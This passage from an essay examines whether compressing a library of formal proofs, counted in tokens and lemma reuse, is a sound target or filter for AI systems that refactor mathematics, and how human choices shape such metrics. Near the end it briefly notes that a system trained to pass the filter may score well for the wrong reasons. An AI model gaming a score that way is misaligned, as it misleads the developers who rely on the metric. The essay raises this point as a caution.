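Even a change that really shortens the library may give a reader more to read. In the formula, n counts every use of a fragment in the library, but a reader benefits only from the uses they come across. Suppose a proof takes 400 tokens when written out in full, and the system replaces eight 40-token fragments with 5-token citations to lemmas. The proof shrinks to 120 tokens, but someone who does not know the lemmas also has to read their statements and proofs, which take another 440 tokens, for a total of 560. If they then read a similar proof, also 400 tokens in full, that cites the same eight lemmas, they will have read 680 tokens instead of 800.

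The saving therefore goes mainly to people who read many proofs from the same library. For them, the new concepts may be well worth learning, as limits and integrals were. But counting tokens understates the work of learning them, because students need practice before they can use a pattern. A system that removes the repeated examples that Gick and Holyoak's readers relied on makes this learning harder.

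Mathematicians have spent years learning the concepts they share. *Chebyshev quotients* notes that they can condense a Lean proof by relying on history and standard arguments that their readers know. A machine that invents its own concepts cannot rely on readers knowing them, so its library might be more unified than Mathlib and still be harder for every living mathematician to read. Penalising unfamiliar names would help today's readers, but it would also discourage a system from introducing a new concept as useful as the limit.

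### Where people's choices come back in

Once the target is fixed, a program can compute it without a reader, and two programs will get the same result. This makes it cheap and allows us to compare different systems. Lindsay and colleagues could reorder their whole library in under four seconds, and Asher and Pellegrino needed no judge to compare the reuse of lemmas in seven libraries. But people have to make several choices before the computation starts:

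- **The corpus.** If one proof in algebra and one in topology use the same 40-token fragment, naming it saves 15 tokens in a corpus that contains both and loses 20 in a corpus that contains only one.
- **The primitive terms.** These determine what a program counts as a token and how much it costs to state or cite a lemma. If a citation cost 40 tokens instead of 5, naming a 40-token fragment would never save anything.
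- **The weights.** Aksenov and colleagues combine their two compression scores, T and I, as βT + (1 − β)I, where someone has to choose β. If one result scores 0.9 on T and 0.2 on I, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7, the first ranks higher only when β is above about 0.45.
- **The reference library.** REFACTOR learned from theorems that people had named, and the AI judge of Proof-Refactor consulted Mathlib to see whether a proof reused existing concepts. As Asher and Pellegrino acknowledge, the library they used as a standard is itself a product of human review.

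These choices limit the target to the weakest grade of independence, though it can still be useful. A target based on Mathlib replaces the judgement of today's readers with that of the people who built and reviewed the library. That may be sensible, since their judgement about which lemmas to keep came from long experience. But a system that imitates the library's structure may not reproduce the reasons for it.

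### A filter instead of a target

A more modest proposal is to use unification as one filter among several. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system that makes mathematical discoveries could rank its results by how much they compress the network of known proofs. They add that independent criteria, including human evaluation, should confirm its choices.

Suppose a system writes 100 versions of a proof, readers could follow 20 of them, and we have time to test only 25. If the score is unrelated to understanding, the 25 highest-scoring versions will include about five that readers could follow, as many as a random selection would. If the score is informative, they might include 15. We would miss the other five, but this does little harm when we need only one.

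Using the score to decide which results deserve attention is riskier than using it to choose between versions of the same proof. A result that introduces an unfamiliar concept may score badly because nothing else in the corpus uses the concept yet, and discarding it would lose the result itself rather than just one way of writing it.

Only tests with readers can establish whether the score is informative, and one test would not settle the question permanently. If developers later train a system to pass the filter, the system may find versions that score well for the wrong reasons, as when the shortest proofs used brute force. The developers would have to test new proofs on readers after each round of training and keep some of the results out of the reward. Filtering with these checks still takes far less of people's time than reading every draft, and it is the use of the score best supported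 by present evidence.
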